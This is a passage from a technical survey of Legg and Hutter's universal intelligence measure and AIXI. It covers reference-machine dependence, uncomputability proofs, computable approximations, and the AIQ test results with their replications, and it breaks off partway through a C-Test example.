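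AIXI can also score close to the minimum if its own prior differs from the one in the measure. Some computable policy scores that low, and with a dogmatic prior for that policy AIXI will do about as badly. Leike and Hutter get a similar result by keeping AIXI fixed and changing the measure. They reuse the environment in which the first action decides all later rewards, make AIXI's first action the losing one, and give that environment 0.999 of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

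Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a theory relative to the reference machine. Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the machine, but every policy is Pareto optimal. Restricting the class of environments to much simpler ones wouldn't change this, because the environments in the proof need only finitely many states.

These theorems show that rigged machines exist but leave open whether ordinary machines disagree badly. Still, a dogmatic machine can be surprisingly close to an ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's count, it can run ordinary programs with an interpreter of only about log₂(1/ε) bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The length of the interpreter in the other direction depends mainly on the length of π's description, which is short for a policy like "do nothing". Making AIXI copy π in every environment may need a much smaller ε,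 and so more bits. But two machines can have short interpreters for each other and still produce very different AIXIs.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) concludes more broadly that any claim about the intelligence of software alone is subjective, because the software's performance depends on whatever interprets it. This differs from Υ's dependence on the reference machine, which affects only how much each environment counts. Υ scores a policy, which already specifies the agent's actions, so the score is the same whatever hardware or interpreter produced them.

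Leike argues in his thesis that asymptotic optimality is the only criterion that is both objective and nontrivial. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp meets a weak form of it whichever reference machine is used. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that shrinks over time, so its average shortfall from the best policy goes to zero. To achieve this, it must take actions that it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the criterion by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, because no agent could do better from there. This makes asymptotic optimality a poor replacement for Υ, and it also doesn't give agents a score.

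### Restricting the machine

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They suggested limiting the machine's size, measured in states and symbols. A small table of rules can't hold a million coin tosses or a chess program, so a strict limit would exclude Müller's altered machine and Hibbard's chess machine. Only finitely many machines have any given size, so a size limit also bounds the length of the interpreters between them.

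A size limit works less well against simple biases, because a machine that favours a trivial game or the policy of doing nothing needs little extra description. Legg and Hutter expected, without proving it, that switching between simple machines would have only a minor effect on highly intelligent agents. They also thought, again without proof, that the order of their simple agents was not very sensitive to the choice between natural machines.

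Even unrigged machines can favour different skills. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) compare machines modelled on two programming languages, Lisp and Prolog. Lisp is built around lists, so a Lisp-like machine gives more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. Prolog is built around logical rules, so a Prolog-like machine favours environments structured by such rules. A very simple machine would emphasise small abstract puzzles, like those in some IQ tests.

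People could agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a minimal one as a "Schelling point", a choice that people can settle on because it stands out. Everyone could still write programs in their favourite language and run them on it through an interpreter. The paper's results concern prediction, where keeping the constants small is enough. For Υ, agreement would give everyone the same scores, but it wouldn't show that those scores were right.

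Leike and Hutter consider requiring that a proposed machine and a trusted one each have a short interpreter for the other. They reject this as a full solution because someone must still choose the trusted machine. Alexander and colleagues suggest that symmetry between rewards and punishments is desirable. Symmetry would remove some bias, but Alexander and Hutter's method can make any machine symmetric, including a rigged one. A symmetric version of Hibbard's chess machine would still test little except chess, although an agent would have to learn from its rewards whether to win or lose.

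*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a class of natural machines can't allow arbitrary weights on machines or on universal mixtures. If it did, it would admit the dogmatic prior, because mixing a punishing environment into a universal mixture produces another universal mixture. This condition excludes some candidates but doesn't identify a machine to use.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

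Müller tried to identify the natural machines using only how easily machines can imitate one another, on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The altered machine that prints s can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the altered one.

When a machine reads a bit, it effectively becomes another machine, one that handles the rest of the input as the original would after that bit. Random bits therefore produce a random walk from machine to machine, which Müller restricts to universal machines. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as weights. Averaging complexity over all the machines with these weights would give a value that didn't depend on anyone's choice of reference machine.

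Müller proved that a random walk among all universal machines does not settle into a fixed division of its time among them. He constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the first reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. If all the bits a machine reads are 0, the walk returns to a fixed ordinary machine. Otherwise it moves to the next machine in the chain. The probability of moving on is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third, and the product of all these probabilities is about 0.29. A walk that starts at the first machine therefore has about a 29% chance of moving along the chain forever, and in the long run the share of time spent at every machine is zero.

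Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares. In Müller's example, a particular string of bits resets every machine in the set to the same one, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But someone has to choose the string and the machine, and the shares depend on that choice.

Müller also found a more general obstacle. If a set of machines works, then applying the same computable relabelling to all their outputs, so that one string takes the place of another, produces a set that works equally well but assigns the probabilities to different strings. For Υ, this would be like exchanging the program lengths of the alternation game and the slide game. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave at least this ambiguity. His theorem covers only his own approach, but nobody has found another approach that avoids the problem.

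### Training before the test and modelling the real world

Another remedy is to keep the same reference machine but let agents train on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness expect that very powerful agents such as AIXI would then score highly on any machine. Training would help against the rigged measure that punishes AIXI's first action, because AIXI would see the punishing environment in most of its samples and could learn to start differently.

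Training is less certain to help a dogmatic AIXI. If the agent chooses its own actions during training, it may keep following π and never learn that leaving π is safe. Training can correct this if a trainer makes the agent leave π and rewards follow, because the punishing environment rules out those rewards and its weight therefore drops to zero. No one has proved how much training would be enough for agents in general, or that the rankings on different machines would then agree. Legg and Veness expect the choice of machine to remain important for more limited agents.

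They also consider a machine that resembles the real world, so that an agent is as likely to meet a given problem in the test as in life. A moderately complex version might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Hibbard would take a smaller step and include numerical operations in the programming language that generates his environments. Short programs would then often produce similar results for similar actions, as physical objects do.

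A realistic reference machine would make the score more relevant to what people want agents to do. But it would be far harder to build than a simple one, and Legg and Veness chose a very simple machine for their own test. It would also be less neutral than Legg and Hutter wanted, because its designers would have to decide which features of our world to include. An agent suited to a very different world could score poorly, however well it learned there.

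## Why the score cannot be computed

Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine, they could not work out every agent's universal intelligence. The weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, K, which no program can calculate however long it runs. Other parts of the calculation are possible in principle but would take far more computing than anyone could ever do. Legg and Hutter describe both obstacles when they discuss AIXI, where working out the expected rewards of all possible plans would be infeasible even if K were computable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the lack of computability "the big crux".

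### Why no program can calculate K

The proof resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive whole number that nobody can describe in under twenty words". There are only finitely many phrases of under twenty words, so some numbers have no such description, and one of them must be the smallest. But the quoted phrase describes that number in thirteen words. The paradox depends on the vagueness of "describe", and replacing descriptions with programs removes that vagueness and turns the paradox into a proof.

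Suppose a program could calculate K for any string. Then a second program could go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose K is more than a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The second program would contain the program for K, a simple loop and the number one million, which takes 20 binary digits. If the program for K had 10,000 bits, the second program might have 11,000. It would then print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K were longer, we could replace the million with a larger number, since the number of bits needed to write a large number is far smaller than its value.

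A program can still approach K from above. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and records the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. This estimate never rises and eventually equals K. But shorter programs may still be running and might print the string later, so there is no general way to tell when the estimate has reached K.

This doesn't prove that Υ is uncomputable, because uncomputable terms can cancel. In Alexander and Hutter's symmetric version, for example, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0 whatever the weights are. Ruling out a general method for calculating Υ takes a further argument from the study of AIXI.

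### Programs that never answer and rewards that exceed the limit

The 2007 class of environments includes only those that always respond and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. No program can check either condition in general.

Turing's halting problem explains why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will stop. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the checker's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. An environment's response can depend on whether some program stops, as in the earlier coin example, so a checker for environments would solve the halting problem and therefore can't exist either.

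The limit on total reward causes the same problem. An environment could give a reward of 0.6 in the first cycle, then test one even number per cycle, starting from 4, and give another 0.6 if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This environment stays within the limit only if every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. If the environment instead runs an arbitrary program and gives the second reward if that program stops, deciding whether it stays within the limit means solving the halting problem.

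A long enough search will find any environment that can exceed the reward limit, but no search can prove that an environment always stays within it. For the requirement that an environment respond, a search can confirm that a response arrives but not that it never will. Legg and Veness therefore had to impose a time limit on programs and use a different rule for rewards in their practical test.

### Why the sum cannot be cut short with a known error

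Legg and Hutter suggested approximating Υ by going through the environment programs from short to long, because the short ones contribute most. Hibbard pointed out that a finite number of environments determines nearly all of the score. But no program can calculate how many are enough.

Legg and Hutter number the environments in a list and take the complexity of an environment to be the complexity of its number. No program can calculate, for every k, a cut-off N(k) beyond which all the remaining environments have a total weight of less than 2⁻ᵏ. If one could, then for k = 1,000 the first environment after the cut-off would have the number N(1,000) + 1. A program could produce that number using only the method for calculating N, the number 1,000 and an instruction to add 1. If this takes 500 bits, the environment has a weight of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is far more than the limit of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for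 all the remaining environments together. If the method for calculating N needs more bits, a larger k leads to the same contradiction.

The remaining weight shrinks more slowly than any computable function that falls to zero, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as "ten to the power of a hundred", and there are always more of them further along the list.

Sorting the environments by program length doesn't help either. If the passwords in the earlier example had 10¹⁰⁰ bits instead of 100, nearly all of those environments would need enormous programs, but their combined weight would depend mainly on how briefly we can describe the password length, which might take a few hundred bits. In either order, an agent that leads after the first million environments may lose its lead later, and no formula gives the remaining weight.

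Having infinitely many environments would not by itself prevent the score from being computed. If environment i had a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), all the environments after the first n would have a total weight of exactly 1/(n + 1), so the first 999 would determine the score to within 0.001. But these weights would depend on an environment's place in the list instead of its simplicity.

### Estimates that converge

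Legg and Veness describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable". The usual term is limit computable, meaning a program can produce estimates that converge to the answer without ever showing how close they are.

This fits the larger class of environments, which includes programs that get stuck. Wyeth and Hutter show that an agent's value in such an environment can be approached from below if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. A program can therefore approach a computable agent's Υ from below by running more and more environments for longer and longer, counting only the reward and weight it has confirmed so far. After a year, it might have established that the agent scores at least 0.3, but it could not rule out a true score of 0.4.

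The 2007 class may be harder, because it leaves out programs that get stuck. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, studied a similar restriction for prediction. Solomonoff's prior gives each string the probability that a reference machine fed random bits will produce output starting with that string. A program can approach this probability from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of length ℓ has printed the string.

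No program can calculate the prior exactly. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence by always choosing the next bit with the lower probability under the prior, or 0 in a tie. The prior's probability for the sequence would at least halve with every bit, so it would approach zero. But the sequence would be computable, and the prior's probability for a computable sequence never falls below some positive number, however many bits are included. If that number were 2⁻⁵⁰ for this sequence, the probability would be too low after 51 bits.

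Solomonoff's prior includes programs that stop after printing a few bits. Leike and Hutter prove that without these programs, the prior is not even limit computable on at least one universal machine. A program then counts only if it prints forever, which no finite output can establish. The result concerns prediction, but it gives a reason to doubt that the original 2007 measure is limit computable on every machine.

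### How uncomputable AIXI is

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that AIXI is not computable on any reference machine. If a program could do what AIXI does, someone could build an environment that contained a copy of the program. The environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acted exactly like the program, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first did something different.

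AIXI would get 0 in every cycle and learn to expect almost nothing from continuing. But the trap's weight would never drop below its initial value, w, for the same reason as in the proof that AIXI stops exploring. AIXI could therefore expect at least w from doing something different. Once its expectation for continuing fell below w, it would have to do so, and the program would no longer match it.

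A similar argument rules out a general method for calculating Υ, at least in the discounted version. Suppose a program could calculate the score of every finite look-up table to any precision. It could then compare tables that begin the same way and differ later, and use their scores to choose actions that came closer and closer to the best ones. But this program would fail in an environment built around it, as before.

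Mathematicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to grade how uncomputable a problem is. These are the levels that matter for AIXI:

- Δ⁰₁: a program can compute the answer.
- Δ⁰₂: the answer is limit computable. Ordinary programs can't reach any higher level, even with guesses that converge.
- Δ⁰₃: the answer would be limit computable for a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program stops.
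- Δ⁰₄: even that machine isn't enough, and it would need a stronger oracle that reports whether machines with halting oracles stop.

AIXI's level depends on how we define value when an environment may end. The iterative definition in Hutter's book adds up rewards over longer and longer histories, and in the limit it counts only histories that continue forever. The recursive definition adds each reward to the value of whatever follows, so it counts every reward the agent receives.

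Leike and Hutter show the difference with an environment that offers two actions. One gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while the other gives a tiny reward followed by endless zeros. Under the iterative definition, the first action is worth nothing because no history continues after it, so the agent takes the tiny reward. The recursive definition counts the reward of 1, so the agent chooses it. The recursive definition is therefore the better account of expected reward, and it also makes AIXI easier to compute.

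The next table gives the level Leike and Hutter prove sufficient in each case. "Within ε" means that after every history the agent's value is less than ε below the best possible.

| Definition of value | Exact AIXI | Within ε of AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative, discounted | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |
| Recursive, discounted | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Either, with a fixed lifetime | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |

Ties make it harder to be exact. If two actions have equal value, a program's estimates for them may swap order forever, and its choice will swap with them. With a margin of ε, the program can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is clearly higher. Since the estimates converge, its choice changes only finitely many times. The margin can shrink towards zero over time, so Leike and Hutter consider it a minor restriction.

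If the agent's lifetime is fixed, the problem has to take that lifetime as an input, because the best policy for any single lifetime, such as ten cycles, is a finite table that some program contains. The hard part is writing one program that finds the right table for every possible lifetime.

It is less clear whether these levels are also necessary. With the iterative definition and discounting, there is a reference machine on which even an approximate AIXI is not limit computable. For the recursive definition, the paper shows only that the problem is at least as hard as the halting problem on some machines, so exact AIXI might still be limit computable.

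Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. If the environment is known, is computable and always responds, a program can compute a policy within ε of the best. Because actions can tie in value, the upper bound for an exactly optimal policy is still Δ⁰₂.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be useful for guiding practical research. A limit-computable agent gives a provisional answer whenever we stop it, and that answer will be close to correct if we have let the agent run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

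Computable agents can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score, even though AIXI itself is uncomputable, as the later work on look-up tables shows. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether some unknown theorem might set a lower limit for computable agents, and remarked that if people scored above a limit for feasible machines, it would prove that something in them was incomputable. A lower limit could apply only to machines with restricted time or memory.

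### What the calculation would cost

Even if someone supplied all the values of K, there would be too many binary strings to go through. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, strings of 100 bits. A computer that processed a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to get through them all, and every extra bit would double the time.

The agent's value in each environment is its average total reward over all possible histories. With four possible perceptions, even an agent that never acts randomly can face more than 10⁵⁴ histories in 90 cycles, about as many as the earlier look-up table had entries. A tester can instead estimate the average from 10,000 runs, and because total reward lies between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.005. The tester has to reset the agent's memory before each run, which is easy with a program but impossible with a person.

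Acting like AIXI takes much more computation than measuring how well a given agent acts, because AIXI must compare plans instead of following one. With two actions and four perceptions, there are 8⁹⁰ (about 10⁸¹) possible histories over 90 cycles. A small random sample of plans is likely to miss the best one if good plans are rare.

### AIXItl and Monte Carlo AIXI

Hutter's AIXItl avoids uncomputability by considering only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It has no way to calculate the true expected reward of following each program. Instead, every program has to output an estimate of its future reward together with its action. AIXItl then works as follows:

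1. Before the first cycle, it searches through all proofs up to a fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward in the universal mixture ξ.
2. In each cycle, it runs all these programs for up to t steps.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

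Without the proofs, a worthless program could win by outputting a huge estimate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the aim as doing at least as well as the best agent that stays within the limits and can be verified by a short enough proof. An excellent program may still lose because it has no short enough proof or because its estimates are too cautious.

Wyeth and Hutter point out that estimating values from below can help prove that AIXItl converges as its limits grow, depending on the strength of the proof system. A program that reports only the reward it has confirmed so far never overestimates, and its estimates approach the true value as it runs longer.

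Hutter estimates that AIXItl takes about t × 2ˡ steps per cycle, because there are about 2ˡ programs and each may run for t steps. With l = 100 bits and t = 1,000, a single action takes about 10³³ steps. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and each further character multiplies the number of steps by 256. AIXItl shows that a computable version of AIXI is possible, but nobody could run it with limits large enough to be useful.

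In 2011 Veness, Hutter and three colleagues built a less general version of AIXI that could run on real computers. Their program, Monte Carlo AIXI, replaced the mixture of all computable environments with a mixture of much simpler models, which predict the next input from a limited stretch of recent history. It chose actions using random trial runs that concentrated on the promising ones, rather than examining every plan. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze.

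These games are now of historical interest, but the program showed that the theory could guide the design of a working learner. Its models could miss rules that depended on events further back, so it was not a universal learner. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) cites the 2011 work and still calls practical approximations a key area of interest.

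### Counting running time as part of complexity

Another way to get a computable measure is to change the weights. Legg and Hutter suggest two replacements for K, both of which count a program's running time as well as its length. They argue that this is intuitive, because people would not usually call a very short algorithm simple if it took an enormous time to run.

Leonid Levin's Kt complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program and takes the smallest total:

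Kt(x) = the minimum of (length of p + log₂ of p's running time), over all programs p that print x

Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to Kt as one more bit of program length. Suppose a 100-bit program prints a string in 2⁶⁰ steps, and a 130-bit program prints it in 2¹⁰ steps. If there are no better programs, K is 100 because it depends only on length, but Kt is 140 because the longer program's total, 130 + 10, is lower than the shorter program's, 100 + 60.

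Kt is computable because the search for the best program is finite. A program that contains the string and prints it gives an upper limit on Kt. Any better program must be shorter than that limit and finish within a known number of steps, so we can run every candidate for at most that many steps.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also favours fast programs, but it assigns probabilities to outputs instead of measuring their complexity. It adds up contributions from all the programs that produce an output, with longer or slower programs contributing less, whereas Kt counts only the best program.

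Replacing K with Kt makes it possible in principle to bound the error from cutting the sum short. Printing a number larger than n takes at least log₂ n steps, so with weights of 2^(−Kt), the environments after the first n have a total weight of at most 1/log₂ n. Getting this bound below 0.001 would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, environments, which is far too many to evaluate in practice.

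Replacing K with Kt would also fail to penalize a very slow environment with a simple number. Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of the environment's number, so Kt would count only the time needed to print that number. A designer would have to count the time the environment takes to respond, and decide how to treat environments that run forever.

Either replacement would change what the measure rewards. Under Kt, running for a trillion steps divides a program's weight by about a trillion. A world with simple laws would therefore count for very little if simulating it took an enormous amount of computation, and our universe might be such a world. Unlike some other definitions of intelligence, the measure would still not penalize agents for their own computation.

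Using Kt would also require more care in choosing the reference machine. Legg and Hutter note that Kt is nearly independent of this choice only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time, with a slowdown of at most a constant factor. They cite the C-Test, a set of letter-sequence puzzles graded by Kt, as evidence that the approach can work in practice.

### Does a definition have to be a test?

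Legg and Hutter respond to this problem by separating a definition from a test. They argue that a definition should capture the concept as clearly and strongly as possible, and that researchers can then look for better ways to test it. They compare Υ with Martin-Löf randomness, a mathematical definition of randomness for infinite sequences.

A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it has no significant regularity, or equivalently if no program can compress any initial segment of it by more than a fixed number of bits. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a collection of tests. A sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern they missed.

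If we defined randomness as passing a fixed set of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence that followed an obvious rule and still passed them all. The sequence would count as random, although anyone who knew the rule could predict it perfectly. A fixed set of intelligence tests has the same weakness, because a programmer can write a special routine for each test. Legg and Hutter conclude that a practical test should not replace the concept it is supposed to measure.

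This is a good defence against the claim that an uncomputable definition is meaningless. Researchers can still use Υ to prove results about mathematically defined agents, and test designers can try to approximate it. But Legg and Hutter wrote at the start of their paper that a definition should ideally be "practically realisable as an effective intelligence test". They concede that theirs cannot be turned directly into one, so the work was unfinished by their own standard.

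The comparison with randomness is also limited, because the ranking Υ gives can depend on the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, whether an infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random does not depend on the choice of universal machine, so statisticians who use different tests are still looking for the same property. Researchers who approximate Υ on different reference machines may be estimating different rankings, in which case their results would differ even if their estimates were perfect.

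## Tests built from the measure and what they found

In 2011 Legg and Veness turned the definition into the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a test that an ordinary computer can run. They had to change several parts of the 2007 formula to do this. Other researchers have kept less of the formula, and some have tested people as well as programs.

### Sampling instead of weighting

Υ is a weighted sum over environments, and a tester can estimate a weighted sum by sampling, without working out the weights. AIQ does this in three steps:

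1. Generate random bits until they make up a complete program for the reference machine.
2. Run the program as an environment, let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of cycles, and record the reward.
3. Repeat this for thousands of programs and take the plain average.

Each extra bit in a program halves both its weight and the probability that random bits produce it. Programs therefore appear in the sample roughly in proportion to their weights, and multiplying by the weights again would count the weights twice. In the earlier example, environments A, B and C had weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the best agent earned 1, 1/2 and 0 in them. A sample of 1,000 draws would contain about 500 copies of A, 250 of B and 250 of C. The average reward would be about (500 + 125)/1,000 = 5/8, the same as the weighted sum.

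This procedure does not require computing K. The 2007 formula counts only the shortest program for each environment, but here every program that computes an environment adds to its chance of selection, with the shortest adding most. Finding the shortest program would require a search, and Legg and Veness note that in an older test, the C-Test, establishing the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs. The drawback of sampling is that the tester learns only the length of one program that computes an environment, not the environment's complexity.

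### Environments in eight symbols

Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine. Two symbols move a pointer left or right along a tape of numbers, and two add or subtract 1 at the pointer. One reads a number from the input and one writes a number to the output. The last two are brackets, which repeat the code between them until the number at the pointer is zero. Any string of these symbols is a valid program and a separate symbol marks the end, so random programs are easy to generate. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random number, because otherwise no environment could involve chance.

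In each cycle, the input tape holds the agent's latest and earlier actions. The program first writes a number for the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and then one for the observation. In the standard version, every action and every number on the tape has one of five values, 0 to 4.

Two short programs are examples of such environments. The program `,..` reads the agent's action and writes it twice. If the five values are evenly spaced on the reward scale, action 0 earns −100 and action 4 earns +100, so an agent that settles on 4 gets the maximum. The program `,%..` reads the action, overwrites it with a random number and writes that number twice, so its rewards average 0 whatever the agent does. Because the sample contains environments like this, even a perfect agent would score below 100.

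Some programs never finish responding, so Legg and Veness allowed each one 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discarded any that went over. They also treated an attempt to write extra numbers as a signal to stop. With that rule, about 90% of programs halted with output in every cycle. They deleted code that cancels itself out, such as adding 1 and then subtracting it, and rejected programs that never read the input or never write a result. An environment that never reads its input can't respond to the agent, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking.

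The first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed. If a random agent averages 30 in some environment, it averages −30 in the reversed copy, so its overall AIQ is 0. Alexander and Hutter later used the same method to make a reference machine symmetric.

Legg and Veness had to drop the 2007 limit on total reward because nobody can check whether a program respects it. They ran episodes of fixed length and counted every cycle equally, because geometric discounting, though simple, gives the least weight to later cycles, when the agent has learned most. AIQ leaves out rewards after the episode ends and environments that need more than 1,000 steps per cycle. The episode length is a free parameter of the kind Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid.

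Hibbard and Alexander worried that the simplest environments would dominate the score. In AIQ they count for a lot, but less than one might expect. The language has ten symbols, including the random instruction and the end marker. If each is equally likely at every position, the chance of getting through twenty symbols without an end marker is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, even though any particular program of that length is extremely rare. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 acceptable programs and found that almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, while a significant share had twenty or more. When they read through some of them, they found programs of fewer than five symbols not very interesting and many of those with thirty incomprehensible.

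### Getting precise scores from fewer runs

Plain sampling is slow because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Halving the error takes four times as many programs, and a single episode may take 100,000 cycles.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of programs needed. The tester divides the programs into groups whose shares of the whole are known, draws more from the groups where an agent's results vary most, and weights each group's average by its share. Suppose two groups each contain half of all programs, and an agent's rewards have a standard deviation of 10 in one and 30 in the other. The best use of 1,000 draws is 250 from the first group and 750 from the second. AIQ groups programs by properties such as length and particular symbol patterns, and adjusts the allocation as results come in. This made the test about four times as efficient. When Legg and Veness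 tested one of their learning agents, the method cut the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20% and concentrated most of the sampling on programs of 20 to 40 symbols.

They also paired their samples in two ways. To compare two agents, they gave both the same programs, so neither could score higher by drawing an easier set. They then ran each program twice, once with its rewards as written and once with them reversed. For the random agent, the two results nearly cancel, so its score settles quickly. For the learning agents, the gain from this second pairing was usually less than a factor of 1.5.

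### How the agents scored

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq keeps the average reward for each action and ignores observations. It usually takes the best action and sometimes tries a random one.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action after each observation, including later reward.
- Q(λ) also gives credit for a reward to actions taken several cycles earlier.
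- HLQ(λ) is a version of Q(λ) that sets its own learning rate.
- Monte Carlo AIXI is the practical approximation to AIXI described earlier.

Every agent except Monte Carlo AIXI, which runs much more slowly, faced 10,000 sampled programs per test. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the best versions of the agents ranked in the order of this list, from Random, which scored 0, to Monte Carlo AIXI, which scored highest. Shorter episodes lowered every learner's score and left the other agents in the same order, but Monte Carlo AIXI lost its lead. Its more elaborate model of the environment takes longer to learn, and attempts to make the agent score as well on short runs failed. Episode length therefore determines whether it wins, just as γ determined whether the quick agent or the explorer won.

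Monte Carlo AIXI has one setting for how many trial runs it uses to plan each action and another for how much recent history its model can use. Increasing the number of trial runs raised its AIQ every time. Increasing the history depth beyond 8 didn't seem to help, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

Legg and Veness also tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, swapped the positions of reward and observation on the tape, and raised the computation limit. The results, including the ranking, stayed qualitatively the same, although larger sets of actions and observations slowed learning.

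They did not claim to have shown that AIQ measures intelligence correctly, and said that no experiment could show that. They concluded that the theory behaves as expected when suitably approximated, and that approximating it presents no insurmountable difficulty. Both conclusions are fair, but getting the expected order is a modest achievement, because a test that put Q-learning below random play would have been plainly broken. Their main evidence on the reference machine is that BF was the first and only one they tried, so they at least didn't search for one that gave the order they wanted. Their small variations all kept the same language, so they give little evidence of what would happen on a machine built around lists or logical rules.

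### Repeating the tests

The Czech researcher Ondřej Vadinský repeated these experiments with newly generated programs. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) reports how far his best score for each agent differed from the original. A minus sign means his score was lower, and the second number is how far the confidence interval extends on either side.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
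|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Monte Carlo AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The four simpler learners' scores closely matched the originals on a scale of 200 points, and the agents' best scores came out in the same order as before. Monte Carlo AIXI did better than before in short episodes and worse in long ones, probably because nobody knew which settings the original test had used.

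AIQ depends heavily on those settings. Vadinský ran 840 versions of Monte Carlo AIXI for 100,000 cycles each, and their average AIQ was 47.5. Versions that planned one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5. The worst group of versions averaged 26.8 and the best 51.9. Among versions that planned further ahead and reduced their exploration over time, those with a history depth of 8 scored slightly higher than those with 16 or 32, so a longer memory can be a handicap in practice too.

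Under Legg and Hutter's definition, each of these versions is a different agent with its own score. When Monte Carlo AIXI beats Q-learning in a test, the comparison is between the best versions that somebody found, and a longer search for good settings might change the result. Vadinský found larger differences between versions of the same agent than between the best versions of different agents.

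Vadinský also contradicted one of the original findings. With 20 symbols instead of 2, 5 or 10, average scores changed significantly, and so did the order of the agents. Every agent except Freq did worse as the number of actions grew, and Monte Carlo AIXI declined the most. Vadinský suspected that he had tuned the agents too closely to the five-symbol version. Even so, the number of symbols is a minor feature of the reference machine, and the ranking should not depend on it if the test is as robust as Legg and Veness hoped.

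Larger observations, by contrast, had no significant effect on average scores. Vadinský noted that some environment programs provide no observation and that others overwrite the agent's action with a random number. He listed the role of observations as an open question. If agents rarely gain from what they observe, AIQ mostly tests whether they can find rewarding actions by trial and error.

In the full published study, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský judged the test reliable but sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine. He added that the differences between agents were limited, so the environments may not be complex enough.

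Later results with newer learners fit that suspicion. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two methods that train neural networks to choose actions, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum AIQ as classical Q-learning, which dates from 1989. The three methods differed mainly in speed. Both newer methods started lower than Q-learning, and Proximal Policy Optimisation learned faster than Vanilla Policy Gradient. The maximum scores were probably similar because the sampled environments offer little that Q-learning's table of values can't exploit, not because the methods are equally capable, since neural networks have mastered many tasks that such a table can't. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning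 in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extended the work to a form of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network.

### Letter puzzles graded by complexity

The C-Test is older than Υ. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced it in 1998 to put the familiar letter series of IQ tests on a mathematical footing. An easy item is

a, d, g, j, ...

The answer is m, because each letter is three places after the last, and the item has a complexity of 9. An item with a complexity of 12 is

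a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ...

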